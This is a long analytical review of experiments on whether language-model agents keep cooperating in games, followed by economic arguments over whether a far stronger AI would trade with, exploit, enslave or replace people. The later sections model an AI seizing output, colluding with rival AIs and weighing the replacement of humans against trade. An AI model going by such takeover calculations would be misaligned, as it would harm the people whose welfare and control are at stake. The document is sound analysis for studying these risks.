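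When the lake could not feed all five agents, six of 40 groups with a dictator reached the end without anyone starving, compared with one of 40 groups that voted. That difference could be due to chance, and this measure does not count expelled members as losses. The average number of agents left at the end was almost the same, 0.47 with a dictator and 0.45 with voting.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent, the manager, a budget to fine and reward four others in a public goods game. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. But agents with a manager could also send messages, and in a separate comparison, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%. The manager may therefore have added little. Neither study found that putting one agent in charge reduced cooperation, but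 neither tested an agent that could take everything.

### When one agent values the resource more

Agents can also differ in how much they gain from a resource while having the same right to take it. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with Google's Gemini Pro. In their quantity game, each agent chooses how much of a good to buy, and the price equals the total that all agents buy:

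payoff = own quantity × (value of a unit to the agent − total quantity)

If a unit is worth 15 to each of two agents and both act selfishly, each buys 5 units and earns 25. If both buy only 3.75, the price falls and each earns about 28.1. But if one buys 3.75, the other can earn about 31.6 by buying 5.625, so this is a social dilemma.

In the run that Yao and colleagues describe, both agents started by buying 5. One cut its purchases to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and both reached 3.75 by round 5. When the researchers made one agent buy 5.625, the other retaliated by buying 5. After they made the first agent cut back to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

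The agents behaved this way when the value of a unit was nearly the same for both. When the gap was large, they switched abruptly to selfish play. To explain this, Yao and colleagues model each agent as if it were maximising

own payoff + θ × others' estimated payoffs − (γ/2) × (difference in quantities)²

Here θ is the weight the agent gives to the others' payoffs, and γ is the weight it gives to buying the same amount as the others. Yao and colleagues inferred both weights from the agents' moves and written reasoning. In their model, γ drops to zero once the payoff from matching the partner falls too far below that of the most profitable reply.

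In a two-agent game, an agent that buys the same quantity as its partner gives up a payoff of (value − 3 × partner's quantity)² / 4, where value is what a unit is worth to the agent. If the partner buys 3.75, the agent gives up about 3.5 by matching it when the value is 15, 19 when it is 20 and 47 when it is 25. A fixed limit on what the agent will give up would therefore make it stop matching suddenly as the value rises. However, Yao and colleagues added the limit to their model to fit the switch they had seen, so the fit does not independently confirm their explanation.

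The agents may also have had less to gain from cooperating. Suppose a unit is worth 20 to one agent and 10 to the other. Under selfish play, the first buys 10 units, the price is 10, and the second has no reason to buy any. The first earns 100, which is the most the two could earn together. Once one agent values the good at least twice as much as the other, selfish play maximises the joint payoff, so there is no longer a social dilemma. Yao and colleagues do not report how far apart the agents' valuations were when play changed, so it is unclear whether the agents could have earned more by cooperating.

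Other studies of unequal agents in markets have conflicting results. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five language-model firms with initial market shares from 35% down to 5% still colluded without an agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found that collusion did not last between sellers with costs of 1 and 0.8 when each chose the strategy that suited its own position. The low-cost seller competed, while the high-cost one tried to preserve some collusion.

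Unequal agents may find it easier to cooperate when each has a different advantage. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two language-model firms sold two products. Each firm had lower costs than its rival for one product and withdrew from the other. Yao and colleagues' game had only one good, which one agent valued more, so the agents could not divide the market this way.

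Yao and colleagues' evidence that models cooperate also depends on what the agents were told to do. The cooperative prompt they print is from a related game in which agents bid for shares of a resource. In it, they told agents that everyone gains if all lower their bids. They also advised agents to start with a low bid, match a partner that bids low and punish one that does not. This is close to telling them to play tit-for-tat. When told only to seek the highest total payoff over many rounds, agents changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves.

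Cooperation also faded as the game neared its end. In round 9, one agent raised its purchases from 3.75 to 4.5, and in the last round an agent bought 5.25, the most profitable reply to a partner buying 4.5. Yao and colleagues explain this by making θ proportional to the number of rounds left. But the agents cooperated more fully, and for longer, than this formula predicts. In a ten-round game, it gives a θ of at most 0.6 in round 5, compared with the 1.0 they inferred from the agents' moves, and at most 0.2 in round 9, compared with an inferred 0.6.

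The pattern also differs between models. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the version that Yao and colleagues cite, also never cooperated in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in that round 57% of the time, even though its partner could no longer respond.

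## Do learned agents stop cooperating when they have little future together?

An agent that cooperates only because it expects to meet its partner again should stop when another meeting becomes unlikely, just as it should stop when it gets a good enough outside option. An agent that cooperates for some other reason might continue even with a partner it no longer needs.

People respond to the chance of meeting again. In a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, participants cooperated 9% of the time when no further round could follow, 27% when the chance of another round was 50%, and 38% when it was 75%. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, put six language models through a version of the same experiment. Each model filled four of the 24 places in a session, and the instructions stated the chance of another round:

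| Chance of another round | People | Six models, average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 31% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 100% | 48% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 99% | 37% | 4% |

With the payoffs the models faced, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.54. The models' average cooperation rate hardly changed when the chance rose past that point, but individual models behaved in opposite ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated even when there was no chance of another round. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, almost always defected, even when another round was likely enough to support cooperation. Defecting was not necessarily a mistake, since mutual defection is always an equilibrium and many of their partners defected too.

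The wording of the instructions affected cooperation more than the chance of future rounds did. The models cooperated 33% of the time when told there was no chance of a second round, but 16% when told the game lasted exactly one round, even though the two games are the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 100% to 37.5%. People cooperated about 10% of the time under both descriptions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning a possible future prompted the models to cooperate.

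### Tournaments with a shorter and shorter future

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested agents with a much shorter future together. They entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten hand-written strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament began with two copies of every player and ran for five phases. After each phase, players that scored above average gained copies and the others lost them. The models were told the payoffs, which were the usual ones, and the chance that a match would end after each round.

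The two main models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024. The last two columns show how often each cooperated immediately after a partner had exploited it:

| Chance of ending | Average rounds | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini, after exploitation | GPT-4o mini, after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 85% | 88% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
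| 25% | 4 | 77% | 87% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2% | 96% | 0% | 16.7% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts. Against tit-for-tat, a player that always cooperates earns 12 points on average and one that always defects earns 8 if the match has a 25% chance of ending after each round. If the chance is 75%, the cooperator earns 4 and the defector 5.3. The last tournament was the only one with matches short enough on average that defecting earned more, and there Gemini defected on nearly every opening move and on every later one. Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled Gemini's written reasons, and 146 of the 148 they could classify referred to the length of the match.

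GPT-4o mini kept cooperating even when it was no longer to its advantage. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance that the match would end but wrote that cooperating could still build trust. But in the tournament with the shortest matches, it retaliated in five of the six cases where a partner had exploited it and the match continued. This suggests that it tends to cooperate at first and then reciprocate, regardless of the length of the game.

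Payne and Alloui-Cros find it puzzling that GPT-4o mini cooperated more when matches were likely to end sooner. The explanation may simply be that short matches consist mostly of opening moves, which players make before they have anything to retaliate against. When matches last 1.3 rounds on average, about three quarters of moves are opening moves. A player that always opens by cooperating will therefore have a higher cooperation rate in short matches even if its strategy doesn't change.

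Gemini's cooperation depended on what it stood to lose, so a strong agent like this would probably abandon a weaker partner it did not need. An agent like GPT-4o mini might keep cooperating, but it would be easy to exploit. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 of the 24 players, and GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase. Each condition had only one tournament, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the drop in Gemini's cooperation from 77% to 2% is too large to dismiss.

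### Some future or none

Newer models also act differently when they have no future together. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the older or smaller GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximise its own points. In single-round games, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

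Repetition raised the models' average payoff. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. The models averaged 1.10 in a single round, but 1.86 when the chance of another round was 0.7, 1.77 when it was 0.8 and 1.84 when it was 0.9.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the chance of another round has little effect on cooperation in repeated games. But with their payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation whenever that chance is above 0.5, and all three values they tested were. An agent that calculated perfectly would have had no reason to behave differently among them. The result is compatible with the collapse of Gemini's cooperation in the earlier tournaments, which happened when the chance was only 0.25.

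Tewolde and colleagues also gave the models a new partner every round, along with a record of what that partner had done before. This should work like repeated play with one partner, because a player who cheats one partner risks punishment by the next, but it worked much less well. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record at all. Their average payoff was also higher when the chance of another round was lower (1.54 at a chance of 0.7 and 1.32 at 0.9), the opposite of the prediction.

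### Cooperation that needs no future

Two of the arrangements in *CoopEval* can support cooperation in a single round. One is a mediator, a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it and announces in advance how it will play. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. In the game above, a player gets 3 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating alone. If the partner delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner refuses, delegating is still at least as good as any other choice, because the mediator will defect.

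The other arrangement is a contract that changes the payoffs. Suppose a player who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would have got by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Each player now does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The models had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect for those who accepted it. The table gives average payoffs over four games, on a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what everyone gets if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more:

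| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their own past moves | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' moves as well | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These averages hide large differences between models. An arrangement that restores cooperation can still leave the less capable party with little of the gain. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate.

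Mediators and contracts replace the threat of future retaliation with enforcement. In the experiment, software made every delegated move and collected every payment, so no player could back out. Suppose a strong player could evade payment three times out of four. Defecting on a cooperator would then earn it 3 minus an expected payment of 0.5, or 2.5, compared with 2 for cooperating. Its partner would expect only 0.5, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Under this contract, the strong player does at least as well by cooperating with a cooperator only if the enforcer can collect at least half the time.

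A mediator that the strong player can override is even worse. The strong player could delegate, wait for the mediator to commit the weak player to cooperating, and then defect, leaving the weak player with nothing. So these arrangements help a weak party only if the enforcer can bind the strong one, and they can hurt a weak party that trusts an enforcer that can't.

Even a perfect enforcer cannot make the strong party sign an agreement. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can sustain any outcome that leaves every player better off than an equilibrium of the original game. Mutual cooperation does not meet that condition if the strong party gains nothing from it, as in Colnaghi and colleagues' model at high α. A mediator does not help in that case because it can only choose moves, but a contract can include a payment to the strong party for cooperating. The repeated payments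 discussed earlier are the same remedy, except that an enforcer makes it possible in a single round.

### Cooperating with nothing at stake

An agent may also cooperate when it has no stake. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each for a ten-round game. In each round, a player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reached 120 units, an equal share of 20 per player, players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe could destroy everyone's savings.

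The researchers varied the risk of catastrophe and left the length of the game alone. If the risk is 10%, a player in a group that pays nothing keeps 36 units on average, compared with 20 in a group that pays equal shares. If the risk is 90%, the figures are 4 and 20. When the risk is zero, paying in is a pure loss and helps nobody. The first column of results shows what each player paid at zero risk under the original instructions. In the others, the instructions used neutral language and said that only the player's own final payoff mattered:

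| Model | No risk, original instructions | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the original instructions, four of the five models paid about as much at zero risk as at any other level. Neutral wording alone made little difference to most of them, but stating the goal nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's payments at zero risk. They seem to cooperate by default when the instructions don't state a goal, and whoever writes the instructions can remove that default with one sentence.

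Several models made contributions that contradicted their own answers about which choice would earn more. Huynh and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna, in separate calls, whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more. The models mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but under the original instructions their contributions stayed about the same at every level of risk above zero. A very cautious player might contribute to avoid even a small risk, but caution cannot explain contributing when there is no risk.

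Models can also defect by default. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, whether or not the group still needed its payment. With five partners who always paid their share, this left the pool at 118. At 90% risk, keeping the last 2 units cut Qwen3-235B's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. Refusing to cooperate at the end of a game is therefore not reliable evidence that a model has thought about its interests.

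### Habit or calculation?

If cooperation is a lasting habit or value, it could survive after an agent stops needing its partner. If it comes from failing to identify defection as the more rewarding choice, then more capable models, or models trained more to pursue rewards, should stop cooperating.

Some comparisons between older and newer models support the second reading. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o often cooperated in a single round, but GPT-5.2 and the other newer models almost never did. Affonso's results, described earlier, are less consistent and show that greater capability does not always remove the tendency to cooperate. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, but GPT-5.4 often did, and so did Claude Opus 4.6, even in the last round.

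Greater capability can also increase cooperation when a game is likely to continue. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, when each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, the older Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85%. With a 25% chance, the rates were 47% and 77%. A model that is better at judging its interests should cooperate more when cooperation serves them and less when it doesn't, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did both.

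Reasoning before each move has less consistent effects. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash earned almost the same with reasoning (0.63) as without it (0.65) when the game was repeated, and almost always defected in a single round either way. Its developer may have trained both versions on similar reasoning, so turning reasoning off does not show how the model would have played without that training.

Reasoning sometimes undermines cooperation even when agents have a long future together. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Seeing more of the past reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21%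 when it could see 80. The agents kept responding to old defections that were still in view.

Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where reasoning hurt it most, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The future was equally long in both cases, so reasoning did not lead the model to cooperate when doing so would have benefited it.

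The same study has evidence that cooperation depends on whether the other player can respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, the seven models cooperated 43% of the time on average when they could see no past moves, which made retaliation impossible, and more than 99% when they could see one round. Reciprocity would explain this, but so would a tendency to continue patterns in the text. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds of a trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

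They also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all from a public goods game. With 80 rounds ahead, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not trained on. The model may have learned to weigh the future, or it may simply have learned to cooperate, since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation. Testing it with a small chance of the game continuing would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that weighed the future would then defect.

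Steady cooperation in a long game does not show whether learned agents would keep cooperating when they have little future together. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper compared these rates with the prediction for a game with a known end, where defection is the only equilibrium. A later correction said that nobody had told the models when the game would end. Without that information, a calculating agent could have cooperated throughout.

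The evidence suggests that many models cooperate by default, but that the newer ones tested in *CoopEval* stop cooperating when told to maximise their own score in a game with no future. Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour is a reason not to assume this of every capable model. The models compared also differ in size, data and training methods, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

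Even a durable habit of cooperating could disappear if users choose agents by their earnings. In *CoopEval*'s simulation, selection by earnings removed the more cooperative models from single-round games but brought repeated games close to full cooperation. Huynh and colleagues found that population size also mattered. When models competed within a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least. At 90% risk, the group reached its target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share.

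### A short future for only one side

The experiments varied the chance that the game would continue, but that chance was the same for both players. When power is unequal, one party may be able to leave while the other has to stay. If the strong party then defects, a weak party that cooperates out of habit will keep losing.

Liu and colleagues did test a one-sided difference, but in memory; both agents had the same long future. When an agent that saw two past rounds played a trust game with one that saw 80, the pair cooperated less than two agents with short memories. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less than its partner, and with Llama 4 Scout the gap was 28 percentage points.

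The pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues comes closer to testing a case where only one agent has a future. As described earlier, some collusion survived even when only one of the two sellers was patient. Habit may explain this, but the short-sighted seller may also not have fully followed its instructions. Only a number in its prompt made it short-sighted, and it could still earn more in later rounds.

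## Would a far stronger AI have reason to trade with people?

A self-interested party keeps cooperating only while it would lose something by stopping. An AI far more capable than people at everything would lose whatever people could still provide. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that this loss could be enough to restrain the AI even if it cared nothing for people. The paper borrows from economists' work on bandits, dictators and competing governments, which sometimes had reason not to take all they could from weaker people.

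### Four settings

In Thompson's example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or take it. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step:

| People's position | The AI's payoffs, highest first | The AI holds back if |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish the AI | Unpunished theft; trade; punished theft | punishing it costs people less than the theft does |
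| They can move to a rival AI | Taking everything; taking part; taking what remains after people leave; trade | δ ≥ (everything − part) / (everything − remainder) |
| They are trapped with one AI | Taking everything; taking part; taking what remains once people produce less; trade | the same |
| The AI has only one chance to take | Taking a surplus; trade; leaving people alone; taking the little they live on | β ≥ leaving people alone / trade |

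When people can punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting its electricity, it trades only if it expects them to punish theft. Suppose people lose 5 by punishing it. They would punish a theft of 20 but not a theft of 3, so the AI could get away with small thefts. However, Thompson's game contains only one theft, and a government that expected many small thefts would have reason to punish the first.

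In the setting with rivals, the AI is too strong for people to punish directly, but equally strong AIs control other territories. If it takes everything people produce one year, they permanently move part of their production to a rival. The AI shows restraint under the same condition that sustains cooperation under permanent retaliation. Here the temptation is taking everything, the reward is taking only a part, and the punishment is taking what remains after the move. The AI never trades, because it gains more by taking a part than by buying. Its restraint reduces people's losses, but they still get nothing in return.

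Even people who cannot leave have less reason to produce after they lose everything, and they may have less to produce with. Thompson follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with secure control over a population has an interest in its prosperity because he lives off what it produces.

In the last setting, the AI has no future dealings to protect. It would take any surplus it found, so people produce only what they need to live on, which is too little to be worth taking. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance for goods people will make later. β is the value of a later delivery relative to an immediate one. If the trade would be worth 50 to the AI and it could earn 30 by leaving people alone and using its resources elsewhere, it will pay in advance as long as β is at least 0.6. A completed trade gives people their best outcome under this game's payoffs, although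 Thompson describes them as worse off here than when they are trapped.

### Taking part each year or everything at once

Thompson gives no numbers, so suppose that people produce goods worth 100 a year. The AI can take 40 every year without reducing production. If it takes all 100 once, it can take only 10 a year afterwards. Restraint then requires a δ of at least (100 − 40)/(100 − 10), or 0.67. The table shows what each plan is worth to the AI in total, with later years discounted:

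| δ | 40 every year | 100 once, then 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 130 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 290 |

At a δ of 0.95, the AI would rather take even 14.5 a year than take everything once. But if people keep producing when it takes 40, it has no reason to take less. A patient AI leaves people something, and the amount depends on how much they need to keep working.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. The model supports a somewhat weaker claim. In the setting with rivals, a short-sighted AI still takes everything in the first year, and leaving only reduces what people lose later. That first seizure could kill them if it included their food.

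Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But δ also depends on its chance of staying in control. If the AI values next year's goods at 0.99 of this year's but has only a 60% chance of still holding the territory then, its δ is 0.59, and in the example it takes everything. Rivals strong enough to offer people a refuge might also make each AI's position this insecure. A long future also restrains an agent only if the agent plans for it, and most of the language-model kings in Borah's game did not.

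Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the short term, because such an AI would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI with power over people would take everything. Both arguments could be right, because a short horizon may make an AI less likely to gain that power but more dangerous if it does.

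Payment in advance works only if people can refuse to produce a surplus, and a much stronger AI might force them to work by threatening something worse than poverty. Thompson sees enslavement as a version of the trapped setting and argues that a patient AI would feed, educate and give medical care to its slaves as far as this raised their output. Thompson's game also ends when people deliver the goods, so it leaves out the possibility that the AI then takes its payment back. People would be safer accepting something they use up at once, such as medical treatment, than goods they have to store.

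### What comparative advantage guarantees

Once people cannot punish the AI, it has reason to keep them only if what it gets from their work is worth more to it than the land, energy and materials they use. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, denies that the principle would protect people, but gives a clear example of how it works. Two countries each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

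| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both hotdogs and buns. But it needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs, and it could make 22.5 buns in that time. Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make 10 hotdogs, so it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs. If Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries get what they want with less work. In Thompson's version, the AI could produce zinc more efficiently than people can, but it has better uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering.

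Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that trade with a far stronger AI could give people a good living. Suppose an AI can use some amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200, so the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much as the AI would. Smith adds that a society made rich by AI could afford to pay well for human work. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly argues that people are limited by time and AI by computing power, and that this difference leaves work for people.

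Comparative advantage does not set a minimum for what the weaker party earns, however. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that it is compatible with wages too low to buy food. In Barnett's model, output depends on labour, capital such as factories, and land:

output = A × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

A stands for technology, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AI can do every job, adding AIs has the same effect as adding workers. When labour and capital both double and land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 2^−c, where c is the exponent on land. With c = 0.1, each doubling lowers the wage by about 7%, and a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital halves it.

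Better technology raises wages, and Barnett thinks it could outweigh the downward pressure from AI workers for many years. That cannot last forever, because technology has physical limits. In an economy without AI, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, since workers would starve and labour would become scarce. If AIs can replace those workers, wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

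Barnett notes that people could still live well on dividends, government support or charity. But dividends and government support depend on someone enforcing people's claims, so they would be little help against an AI that nobody could punish, unless people had bound it before it became that strong.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. In the model, AI can eventually do all work, and the wage for a job settles at or below the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. Total wages never fall below their level before AI, because workers could always work in a zone without AI and produce as much as before. Restrepo assumes here that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are also scarce, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them, though Restrepo expects the damage to be limited because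 AI would also help expand their supply.

Restrepo's model also casts doubt on Thompson's division of labour, in which people supply the zinc and the AI does more advanced work. If zinc is essential, a growing economy needs ever more of it, and a fixed number of people cannot keep up. AIs therefore end up producing zinc as well, and people's zinc is worth only the computing power it saves. As computing power grows, the share of income that goes to human labour approaches zero. If people stopped working, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed." The AI would still gain something from human work, but only a tiny amount compared with everything else it had.

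### When land is worth more than work

Even a tiny stake in people would give the AI a reason to keep them if it gave up less than that by doing so. Yudkowsky argues that it would give up more. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest would lose only that fraction by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to pay. Selling him a cookie that he values at $77 would not work either, if he could buy the same cookie more cheaply elsewhere. For trade to give the AI a reason to leave people their sunlight, they would have to use it to produce something the AI values more than what it could make with the same light.

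Yudkowsky and Smith both discuss horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things. But once motor vehicles arrived, the land and labour used to keep horses earned more in other uses, and the number of horses collapsed. Sylvania's gain from trade likewise assumes that it keeps its land. If Freedonia could seize the land and send its own workers there, it might gain more than by buying hotdogs.

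Thompson's AI can trade, take or leave people alone, but it cannot put their land to another use. Suppose that the AI in the earlier example has one more plan. It takes the 100, spends 200 on replacing people with machines, and from the following year earns 60 a year from the same land and energy:

| δ | 40 every year | 100 once, then 10 a year | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 110 | −40 |
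| 0.75 | 160 | 130 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 290 | 1,040 |

People are now safe only if the AI's δ lies between 0.67 and about 0.88. A less patient AI takes everything, and a more patient one replaces them because it is willing to wait for the larger income. Patience protected people in Thompson's model, but here too much of it endangers them. If the machines earned less than 40 a year, replacing people would never pay, however patient the AI was. The dispute about trade is largely about whether the AI would earn more by trading with people or by replacing them.

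Smith accepts that people could lose this comparison. In a 2026 reprint of the essay, Smith writes that comparative advantage can secure good jobs for people if AI faces limits that they do not. A shortage of chips is such a limit, but a shortage of energy is not, because people need energy too. If more energy were all it took to run more AI, starving people to free up energy could make economic sense. Smith doubts that energy is the only bottleneck, since the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years, but still wants laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy. Such laws would work only if a government could enforce them against the owners of AI, or against the AI itself.

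The two sides therefore disagree more about the limits AI will face than about the principle of comparative advantage. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are too different from AIs to be replaced as horses were, but acknowledges that comparative advantage does not guarantee people enough to eat.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But they would also need to have something the AI wanted, and an AI that can supply itself may not want anything they have.

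### Would rival AIs compete for people?

Moving to another AI helps people only if that AI takes less from them. Thompson assumes that it would, perhaps because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent, but mentions that people could be trapped if, for example, the AIs collude. In the pricing experiments, even simple learning algorithms kept prices high without communicating, so collusion is a serious possibility.

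Suppose that people always move to the AI that takes the smallest share of their output. Competition would bring that share down to 20%, but the AIs would earn more if they all took 40%. Two AIs with half the people each would then get 20 a year out of a total output of 100. If one took slightly less than 40%, it would attract everyone and get nearly 40 for a year. Competition would then leave each with 10 a year. By the condition for permanent retaliation, the two can keep colluding if their δ is at least 20/30, or 0.67. Ten AIs would need a δ of about 0.95. A few patient AIs could therefore collude easily, but a larger number would find it harder. Differences between the AIs might also help people, as unequal patience helped buyers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues.

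Very fierce competition would create another problem, because an AI left with too little from trade would do better by seizing everything. In the earlier example, an AI with a δ of 0.95 prefers to take everything once if rivals push its yearly take below 14.5, so people can't safely bargain it below that level.

The threat to leave also becomes ineffective if the AI wants land. People who move take their skills and some of their equipment, but they leave the land behind, so the AI would not have to remove them.

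Rival AIs might also fight each other. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a single dominant AI seems preferable at first, because conflict is less likely once one party is dominant. Clifton adds that research on the balance of power between states complicates this view. If the first impression is right, the rivals that give people a choice of trading partners would also increase the risk of people being caught in a war.

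### Concern instead of trade

An AI that cared about people would not need to profit from them. Yudkowsky calculates that the human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI might provide this if it cared even a little about people, but wealth alone would not lead it to do so.

The model of Colnaghi and colleagues has no place for concern, but it is easy to add. Suppose that the strong player values each unit of the weak player's payoff as much as θ units of its own. Helping costs it c and gives the weak player (1 + α)b, so it gains by helping whenever

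θ(1 + α)b > c

This holds even in a single round, and even if the weak player never helps in return. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the strong player needs the following values:

| α | w needed to reciprocate without concern | θ needed to help unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | impossible | 0.24 |

Greater power undermines reciprocity because the strong player gets less back, but it supports help given out of concern because the same sacrifice does more good.

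A strong player that cares too little about a weak player to help it unconditionally can still have reason to reciprocate. At α = 0.7, a selfish strong player loses 0.1 in every round of mutual cooperation. If its θ is 0.1, it also counts a tenth of the weak player's gain of 1.3, so mutual cooperation is worth 0.03 to it. Under the condition for permanent retaliation, it then cooperates if w is at least 0.88. If θ is 0.2, it cooperates if w is at least 0.27.

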